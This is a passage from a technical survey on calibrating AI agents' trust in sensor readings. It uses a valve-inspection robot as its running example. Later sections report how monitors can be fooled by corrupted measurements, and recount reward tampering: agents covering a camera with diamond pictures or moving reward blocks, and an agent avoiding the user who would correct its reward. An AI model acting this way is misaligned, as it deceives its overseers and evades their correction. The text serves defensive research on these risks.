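The coefficient is 0.88 if wrong responses have an average perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.1, and 0.5 if the averages are equal. The reward for the decision is three times the coefficient for the right action, twice the coefficient for a near miss, and the coefficient itself for any other action. The model also gets rewards for the content and format of its response.

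| Result on When2Call | Untrained | GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| False direct answers | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| Unsupported tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| Overlap of right and wrong decisions | 34.5% | 70.2% | 35.3% |

GRPO alone nearly eliminated unsupported tool calls, but the model more often answered directly when it should have called a tool. In the plant, that would mean fewer needless walks and more valves opened without a check. TRUST greatly reduced false direct answers but produced more unsupported calls than GRPO. On ToolSandbox, which has longer tasks, GRPO lowered the overall score from 52.9 to 39.4, while TRUST raised it to 56.4. Zhou and colleagues attribute GRPO's low score to excessive caution about calling tools.

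It isn't clear why the coefficient restores the difference in perplexity. As the formula is written, every response to the same prompt gets the same coefficient, and GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a wrong response doesn't get a higher reward for being uncertain. The coefficient only changes how much the choice of action counts relative to the rest of the reward.

The reward also counts answering directly when a tool is needed as a near miss. For the inspection robot, confusing "open" with "check" is the most dangerous mistake, so an engineer adapting this reward would have to change that rule. A tool call in these tests usually fetches missing information, while the robot's check tests information it already has.

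Yaldiz and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and add a separate loss for the decision token. The loss uses a target probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions not used in training, the three model sizes had expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.053, 0.019 and 0.018, compared with 0.115, 0.067 and 0.049 under ordinary GRPO, and accuracy was slightly higher. On CommonsenseQA, supervised training still gave a lower ECE, and the added loss lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by between one and three points.

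The target is still too confident. If a decision among K options is right with probability f, the average target for the chosen option is

$$f+\frac{1-f}{K}$$

With two options, a model that learned this target exactly would state half its true doubt. A robot trained this way to label readings as correct or false would state a doubt of 0.01 when its true doubt was 0.02. Because 0.01 is below the lower threshold for a perfect check, 0.011, the robot would open the valve without checking. A Brier loss on whether the decision was right would not have this bias. The researchers found that recalibrating the model after their training usually gave the best calibration overall.

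Zhang and colleagues' method gives extra weight to attempts whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly, including successes it had predicted as failures. By default, it counts these attempts twice when training the policy. The table compares this method with ordinary training and two controls. Judging by their names, one control gave the extra weight to random attempts and the other only to failures.

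| Training | Science questions: average accuracy | Science questions: failures among predicted successes | Tool use: average accuracy | Tool use: failures among predicted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Failure-only | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Prospective Hindsight | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

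The accuracy gains can't be credited to the prediction errors, because random weighting did as well or better. The evidence for more reliable predictions is stronger, but most of the improvement on science questions also appeared in the failure-only control. Zhang and colleagues also report that the main problem was overconfident failures in single-step tasks but underconfident successes in a longer task. Simply lowering confidence would therefore worsen the underconfidence in the longer task.

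The same weighting would bias a trust head if an engineer applied it to the head's loss. Suppose 2% of readings are false and the head expects every reading to be correct. Counting each false reading twice would teach it an error rate of 0.04/1.02, or 3.9%. The engineer could still use the extra weight to train the policy, as Zhang and colleagues do.

### Search results, verifiers and grounding

Searching for evidence can also make a model overconfident, even without further training. *Look It Up* (2025) compared four commercial models' stated confidence in an answer with and without web search. Search improved overall accuracy but made every model's stated confidence less reliable.

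| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Brier score without search | Brier score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

A model that always stated 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. All four models did better than that without search and worse than that with it. They became more confident after searching, as one would expect if they gave too little weight to the chance that a page was wrong or irrelevant. But these figures don't distinguish errors caused by false pages from errors caused by misreading true ones, so a trust head would need labels for the pages themselves.

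A tool that tests a claim can give a better estimate of whether it is true than the model's own confidence. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, the external verifier was better calibrated than the models it checked. When the models gave their confidence along with the answer instead of afterwards, it averaged 0.91 rather than 0.87 and was still less well calibrated than the verifier's score. This study and *Look It Up* used different questions and models, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in results comes from the type of tool.

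*CalVerT* (2026) gives an agent two scores while it works on questions that require outside knowledge. One is its confidence in an answer, and the other is a *grounding score*, which estimates whether the retrieved text supports a claim. The researchers tested the confidence score on 300 trivia questions that the model Qwen3-32B answered without sources, and the grounding score on a benchmark of claims paired with retrieved passages. When the grounding score was high, the passage supported the claim at least as often as the score implied.

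According to its title, *CalVerT*'s grounding scores improve both action and learning. That would support showing an agent an estimate from a separate system, as Vath did with the object detector's confidence. But a grounding score measures whether the retrieved text supports a claim, not whether the text is true, so it isn't a trust estimate. If an outdated maintenance record lists a valve as safe, the claim "the valve is safe" is perfectly grounded but may be false. If a passage has a 95% chance of supporting a claim and, independently, an 80% chance of being right, the chance that the claim has support from a correct passage is only 76%. An agent needs both numbers, and *CalVerT* supplies only the first.

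### Agents that act against their own beliefs

An estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* measured how often agents fail to do so by comparing their actions with the lists of possible answers they write beforehand, which show their beliefs about a hidden answer. Depending on the model and benchmark, untrained models answered on 3% to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several possibilities. After training with the paper's method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), the range was 0.1% to 2.2%.

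The researchers trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes finding an object under a cup. They also tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small movable window and has to identify what it shows. In RoboQuest, it searches for and handles objects in simulated kitchens. Training with RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training with GRPO and a reward only for the final answer, which is the same for a lucky guess and a well-supported answer, lowered it by 1.0 point.

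The researchers then split the gain into the part that came from answering with more evidence and the part that came from answering better with the same evidence.

| Benchmark | Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before and after | Gain from more evidence | Change with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% and 51% | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% and 12% | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
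| RoboQuest | 36% and 74% | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

The agents gathered more evidence by taking more steps, but the steps themselves did not improve. On Pro-Worlds, a step by any of the agents raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for a step by the teacher, which knew the exact probabilities. The reward explains part of this gap, because an answer given too early could lose more than 7 units, while a step that revealed nothing typically lost 0.2 to 0.5 compared with the best step. When the researchers changed the training in a further run to reject uninformative steps, the share of useful steps rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on HiddenGames tasks but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. An engineer who rewards a robot only for checking before it acts should therefore not expect it to learn which gauge to check.

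The trained agents also rechecked answers without regard to need. On tasks with objects on a table, an agent whose list had narrowed to one answer responded at once on 78.5% of turns with insufficient evidence and 78.6% of turns with sufficient evidence. On the other turns, it usually tested the answer again, for example by lifting the cup it had named. These extra checks rarely corrected a mistake. After 66% of these checks, the next list named the same wrong answer.

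When software outside the agent rejected the untrained agent's first answer and prompted it to make sure it had enough evidence, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks. The software had no access to the pictures, so it gave the same reminder whether or not the agent had good reason to answer.

Every observation in these tasks was true, so the study doesn't show whether an agent can recognize a false one. But even a robot with an excellent trust head could have the same gap between belief and action. An engineer should therefore count how often the robot opens a valve without checking first when its doubt is above the threshold, and report this separately from the head's calibration.

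The study also found that, across all episodes, wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15% after training, mostly because agents misread pictures that were enough to answer the question. A head that judged only whether a picture was accurate would correctly give these pictures high trust and miss the misreading. The labels for a robot that reads dials should therefore compare the true pressure with the value the robot uses, so that misreadings count as errors too.

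### Beliefs that are too cautious

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) made the agent's actions depend more directly on its beliefs by splitting the agent into two models. One lists claims about the state of the environment and labels each with a degree of belief, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "doubtful" and "unknown". The other chooses an action from the goal, this list and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history.

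The researchers trained both models on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the agent with the list completed 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning to act directly from the history. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 72.8% and 58.3%. On cooking games, however, the larger model did worse with the list, completing 69.0% compared with 75.5% without it.

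When the researchers reduced the scale to "confirmed" and "unknown" and retrained the agent, its success rate fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with the larger model and from 72.8% to 68.3% with the smaller one. This is some of the best evidence in these trials that an agent can act on degrees of certainty as well as report them.

The labels were often too cautious. In the first few steps of a game, 68% of the claims labeled "unknown" were true, and in later steps 54% were. The confident labels were more accurate, since at least 91% of "almost certain" claims and 95% of "confirmed" claims were true. The Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored, although the paper describes it as better than chance.

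Part of the problem is that the researchers converted "unknown" to a probability of zero, although the agent's instructions define it as having no evidence. For claims that are true 68% of the time, an estimate of 0 gives a Brier score of 0.68, while an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.25. The reward may also have encouraged cautious labels, because it was higher when the agent spread its claims evenly across the scale, even when the agent had already seen enough to be sure of most of them.

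Singh and colleagues argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because an underconfident agent keeps gathering evidence. In the gauge example, a needless check did less harm than a missed one. But a severely underconfident robot takes its fallback action without checking, so it gathers no evidence. The benefit of caution depends on the agent having a useful check and choosing to make it.

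The agent can't use these labels to express doubt about an observation. The instructions define "confirmed" as something the agent has directly observed, which works in a game where room descriptions are always true. In the plant, if the gauge's needle stuck at a safe pressure, the agent would label that pressure "confirmed". The agent would need separate claims about the gauge, such as "the needle is probably working", and training episodes in which some observations were false.

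It is also unclear how much an agent gains from rewards for accurate beliefs. Without the two rewards that checked the claims against the game, the larger model's average success fell only from 79.3% to 75.3%, and on cooking games it rose from 69.0% to 82.0%. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, an extra reward for an accurate list left Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking's accuracy about the same on HiddenGames and lowered it from 55.5% to 45.8% on RoboQuest.

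Training the belief model and the policy together made a larger difference. When Singh and colleagues froze the belief model and trained only the policy, the larger model's success rate fell to 56.7%. The policy in that system had little to rely on besides the list, but a robot's policy that also receives every past reading could learn to ignore the trust estimate. An engineer can test for this by changing the trust estimate while keeping the readings the same, and checking whether the robot's choice changes.

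## When the observation or the check can be manipulated

A trust head learns from accidental errors. An intruder who wants the robot to open an unsafe valve can choose errors that were not in the head's training data, and can also interfere with the check. The agent itself may gain from false observations if its reward depends on them.

### Why past calibration is no guarantee

Suppose an engineer tests the head on 10,000 readings with a doubt of 0.005 and finds that 50 are false, so the head is well calibrated on those readings. But an intruder needs only one kind of false reading that the head gives a doubt of 0.005, and can then show it to the robot repeatedly. If 2% of the readings with this doubt come from the intruder, the doubt should be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 0.025. This is more than twice the lower threshold of 0.011, so the robot opens valves when it should have checked first.

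The engineer can't estimate that 2% from past faults. It may also be much higher at the valves where an accident would do the most damage, because the intruder chooses the valve as well as the reading. Leaving whole kinds of fault out of training shows how the head performs on unfamiliar faults, but nobody designed those faults to deceive it.

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how well several defences hold up when the attacker adapts to them. Their system predicts how many more cycles an engine can run and uses that to decide whether the engine needs maintenance. They slightly altered the sensor data from simulated jet engines so that healthy engines seemed close to failure. The fixed attack made the same alteration every time. For the adapted attack, they searched for alterations that worked against each defence. The table gives the share of readings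 from healthy engines that led to a false order for immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Training the predictor to resist attacks | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Rejecting uncertain predictions | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Rejecting unusual sensor data | 0% | 50.4% |
| Comparing each prediction with the engine's recent history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

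An engineer who tested only the fixed attack would have chosen to reject unusual sensor data, a defense that then failed on half the readings. The comparison with recent history held up better because an engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. This limits how far an attacker can shift a prediction in one step without setting off the alarm.

The 4.6% applies to an attacker who alters a single reading after a clean history. An attacker who shifted every reading a little also shifted the history, and caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy readings. The false alarm rate fell to 48.0% when the system updated its reference only at inspections every 25 cycles. It was 65.5% with inspections every 50 cycles, because the reference was then too old to reflect the engine's present condition well. A robot that compares a gauge with its own past readings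 has the same weakness, so it needs an occasional reference that the attacker can't alter.

### Sources that fail together

Like dirt in a shared pipe, an intruder can cause shared errors, but an intruder can affect every gauge at once. Suppose each gauge shows either "safe" or "unsafe" and is wrong 1% of the time because of its own faults. Another 1% of the time, an intruder in the plant's network makes all the gauges show the same false reading. The table shows the doubt that remains when all the gauges the robot consults agree.

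| Gauges that agree | Doubt if the robot assumes independent errors | True doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.010 |

The third gauge adds nothing, because almost every false agreement now comes from the intruder. If an accident meant a loss of 1,000, a robot that assumed the gauges' errors were independent would expect to lose about 0.4 by opening the valve after two gauges agreed. The true expected loss is about 10.3, slightly more than the loss of 10 from falling back. An engineer should therefore work out which sources a single intruder could change, and count each such group as one source.

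A check that uses the same false data can even do harm. In one version of the system that Arunkumar and colleagues tested, a second program used a fixed rule to work out the correct decision from the sensor data. If the language-model agent had decided differently, the program made it try again. When the researchers altered the sensor data, adding this program raised the rate of harmful decisions from 54% to 88% of the cases in which one was possible. Without the program, the agent had cautiously ordered an inspection in 102 of 300 attacked cases. The program rejected those decisions and made the agent follow the false data.

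The same program stopped every attempt to change the decision by planting false instructions in a maintenance document. In those tests the sensor data were true, so the program had a source that the attacker couldn't reach. This success follows from the design, because an attack counted as successful only if the decision differed from the rule's.

### How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

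Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, derives exactly when a monitor can still guarantee safety in a mobile-phone network where a learned controller spreads traffic between cells. The monitor watches the load and hands control to a simpler, verified controller, called the fallback, before any cell becomes overloaded. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. Some measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can own, and others from counters inside the base stations.

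Leaving out random noise, the measurements at step k are

$$y_k = Cx_k + a_k$$

where x<sub>k</sub> is the load on each cell and C describes what each channel measures. The attacker's changes, a<sub>k</sub>, can take any values but affect at most q channels. The network is *2q-sparse observable* if the remaining measurements, collected over time, still determine the load after the removal of any 2q channels. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a monitor to guarantee safety without interrupting the learned controller while the load is still well within limits.

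A simple case shows why the number is 2q. Suppose four gauges measure the pressure in one pipe and an intruder controls two of them. The true pressure is unsafe, but the intruder makes those two read "safe". The robot gets two "safe" readings and two "unsafe" ones. It knows that at most two gauges are false, but either pair could be the false one, and no calculation can determine which. With a fifth gauge, three readings would show the danger. In the phone network, the attacker likewise hides half of the evidence that a cell is overloaded, and the remaining half looks like an attack on different channels.

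Al-Eryani ran the attack on a simulated ring of six cells with six handset channels and two trusted counters. This network can tolerate one false channel, but the attacker controlled two. The table gives the results for four monitors, where overload means a load above 1.

| How the monitor handles the ambiguity | Highest load | Switch to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
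| Fits a single estimate to all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches if any possible load is near the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Switches as soon as the readings are ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |

The first monitor's estimate of the load kept falling while the true load passed the limit at step 16. The other three kept the network safe, so failing the condition doesn't make an accident inevitable. The third monitor considers every load that fits the readings, and Al-Eryani proves that, without noise, this rule never misses a dangerous load. But the monitor can no longer leave a safe network alone, because a harmless state could have produced the same readings as a dangerous one.

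### Trust scores based only on messages

Some designers propose supervising groups of agents by comparing their messages. Each agent gets a *trust weight*, which is high if its messages match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani proves that if an attacker can manipulate every message such a monitor reads, the monitor can't be guaranteed to detect an attack, however well it detects ordinary faults.

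The demonstration used five agents that reported what they inferred from overlapping sets of channels. The agents reported honestly, but their measurements were false in a consistent way, so their messages agreed and no agent's trust weight fell below 0.48 during the run. The network left its safe range at step 16, and the load eventually reached 35.1. To show that the score could detect a false report, Al-Eryani made one agent report something wrong, and its weight fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

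An alarm set at 0.5 would have sounded at some point in this run. But the operator couldn't have used it to tell whether the network was in danger, because a safe network with different channels corrupted could have produced the same messages. The score measures whether the agents agree, and the attack makes them agree on something false. A trust head whose only inputs are messages from other agents would have the same limitation.

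The proof covers an attacker who can reach every message. If the attacker can reach only a few, comparing messages can still work, provided enough honest channels remain. For the attack to work, the attacker must influence the learned controller as well as the measurements, and the controller must be able to push the network into the hidden state. The attacker also needs a precise model of the network. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with a 1% error, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials. With a 0.5% error, it left them in 76%.

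The safety guarantee assumes a simplified linear network, noiseless measurements and a fixed set of corrupted channels. The other half of the result holds even with noise, because two states that produce identical measurements remain indistinguishable when noise is added to both. The numbers come from one small simulated network and would differ on other networks.

### Channels outside the attacker's reach

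The usual advice is to connect at least one agent to a measurement the attacker can't change, but one such channel may be too few. If every other channel could be false, the trusted channels alone must show whether the system is safe. In Al-Eryani's ring, two trusted counters weren't enough for this, and the network tolerated one false channel. With three counters, it tolerated all six handset channels being false at once.

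The robot needs trusted readings only of what determines whether the valve is safe to open. One trusted gauge is enough if it measures the only pressure that matters. If the pressure on the far side matters too, the robot also needs a trusted reading there. When Al-Eryani defined safety by the total load instead of the load on every cell, the ring with two counters tolerated three false channels instead of one.

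The number of false channels the ring can tolerate also depends on where the trusted channels go. It can tolerate two if the two counters are in neighbouring cells, but only one if they are on opposite sides. Neighbouring cells wouldn't be best in every network, so an engineer has to calculate where to put the counters instead of just spreading them out.

Trusted measurements don't help against an attacker who creates a real danger. In another simulation, the attacker's phones placed extra load on one cell, and every measurement was true. The fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five. The monitor detected the overload and switched to the fallback in time, but the fallback didn't have enough power to correct it.

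### Attacks that force a fallback

An intruder may want to halt the plant rather than cause an accident. If the robot stops whenever its readings seem very unreliable, the intruder only has to make true readings seem that way.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested such an attack on their own system, which hands a decision to a person when a prediction looks physically implausible. They altered the sensor data and made the system hand over 96.1% of decisions. It took no wrong action, but the average decision cost $43, compared with $6.90 in normal operation. These costs assume each handover takes half an hour of a planner's time and costs $45.

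They offer no tested defence, but they point out that the attack is easy to notice. They calibrated the system to hand over no more than 5% of normal readings on average, so a much higher rate across many engines would suggest an attack. They also recommend a limit on handovers, but someone then has to decide what the system does when it reaches the limit. If it goes back to trusting its readings, an attacker can use up the limit and then send the harmful reading. A limit on the robot's checks has the same weakness.

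The robot in the gauge example falls back without a check when its doubt is above 0.9, so an intruder can make it fall back needlessly by making true readings look false. Suppose only 5% of the readings with doubt above 0.9 are false. The robot loses 10 each time it falls back, but with a perfect check it would lose an average of 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.5. An engineer who suspects such an attack should therefore have the robot check some of these readings, using a gauge the intruder can't reach.

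Better measurements don't completely remove the problem. In Al-Eryani's network, an attacker who can push the load up to the monitor's alarm level can trigger the fallback at any time, so the plant has to be able to run on the fallback for long periods.

### When the agent gains from a false observation

So far the attacker has been an outsider, but an agent whose reward depends on what it observes, like the self-driving car with the faulty GPS receiver, has a similar motive to manipulate its observations. The 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues, the latest version of a paper from 2019, explains when an agent has this motive and how a designer can remove it.

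A causal diagram can show the agent's actions, the state of the world, the observations and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can gain by influencing a quantity only if that quantity lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may have no motive to influence the quantity.

One example is a small grid where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can also stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering the whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal area. Covering the lens makes the goal area harder to reach if the agent also uses that camera to find its way, but not if the reward depends on a separate camera.

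The table gives four remedies. The first three prevent the agent from tampering with the reward function, and the fourth deals with false observations.

| Remedy | What the agent tries to maximize | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | The reward that its present reward function gives to predicted future states | The agent must plan as if this function will never change |
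| Direct learning | The reward people intend, with their feedback as evidence | The designer must specify how feedback relates to what people want, even after tampering |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward people would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | The agent must predict what people would have done |
| Belief-based reward | A reward calculated from its belief about the state of the world | The reward function must interpret the belief correctly, and observations must sometimes reveal the truth |

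All four also assume that the agent's reward function, feedback or beliefs affect the world only through its actions. The first remedy's requirement matters because an agent that expects its reward function to change may try to prevent the change. In the grid, an agent that wrongly gets reward for rocks would avoid the user who could correct it. An agent that ignores future changes passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

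With a belief-based reward, the agent gains nothing by covering the lens, because it remembers doing so and still believes the diamonds are elsewhere. The agent must also plan as if the model that produces its beliefs will stay the same. Otherwise it may try to prevent changes to that model, including improvements.

If the robot is rewarded for believing that its readings are trustworthy, it can earn more by choosing readings that are easy to trust. Suppose its bonus for each reading equals its trust estimate, which is 0.99 for a clear dial in the dry hall and 0.60 for a dial behind steam. The robot then gains 0.39 more by reading the clear dial again than by visiting the steam line. Freezing the trust head stops the robot from changing its estimates, but not from choosing observations that produce high ones. The reward should therefore depend on whether the valves are in the right position,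 and the robot should use the trust estimate only to decide how to act.

Everitt and colleagues did not test any of these remedies in experiments. The remedies also address only the agent's own incentives. A belief-based reward gives a robot no reason to deceive itself, but it does not prevent an intruder from deceiving the robot.

### Experiments on tampering

REALab, the simulator by Kumar and colleagues, can store the current reward as the distance between two movable blocks. If the agent moves one block, the reward is wrong until the simulator next writes a value, but moving the other causes a permanent error.

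In the first experiments, reported in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a room that also contained the blocks. An agent that learned from the stored reward went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent that copied demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, although it did somewhat worse than the policy it copied.

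A third agent learned from advice about the long-term value of each action. It collected apples until it happened to come near a block, then picked the block up. It chose the action with the best immediate score at each step, so it never planned a trip to the blocks. A short test in which no apple lay near a block could have missed the problem.

Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely as agents become more capable. The risk is also higher when the task requires the agent to handle the things that produce its feedback. For example, a robot that cleans gauges has more opportunities to disturb them than one that only photographs them. Training on recorded data reduces these opportunities, but they return if the robot collects new data between rounds of training.

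### Separating the action from the feedback

Uesato and colleagues' remedy, *decoupled approval*, uses a supervisor who scores how good an action would be. In ordinary training, the agent receives a score for the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the scoring can raise its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks for a score on another, drawn independently from the same policy, and it learns only from that score.

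Suppose the correct score is 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving the block adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent gets 10 for moving the block and 1 for collecting the apple. Suppose instead that the agent uses decoupled approval and moves the block half the time. The tampering then adds 5 on average, whichever action the agent asks about. The average score is therefore 6 when it asks about the apple and 5 when it asks about the block, so training favours the apple.

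The general proof uses the average change that training makes to the policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true score for action k in state s, and c is the amount that tampering adds. The term ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the policy that makes k more likely. This term averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so the effect of c also averages to zero because c doesn't depend on k.

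In the REALab experiments, standard algorithms led to tampering, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed the task well. The supervisor didn't need to recognize tampering, which helps because people may fail to notice it. But the supervisor in these experiments was artificial, and its scores were accurate by design.

The method requires that tampering add the same amount to every score, so the proof fails if the agent can persuade the supervisor to approve of tampering in particular. The supervisor must also judge the long-term consequences of each action, because the agent considers only the next score. A version based on Q-learning must also correct for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the agent can learn to tamper.

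The proof doesn't carry over directly to the labels for a trust head, because a corrupted gauge can turn a "false" verdict into a "correct" one rather than add the same amount to every verdict. An engineer can still separate the robot's choices from its feedback by having an outside program randomly choose which readings a person checks. The robot then can't steer the checks towards readings it has made look correct, provided it also can't alter the instrument the person uses.
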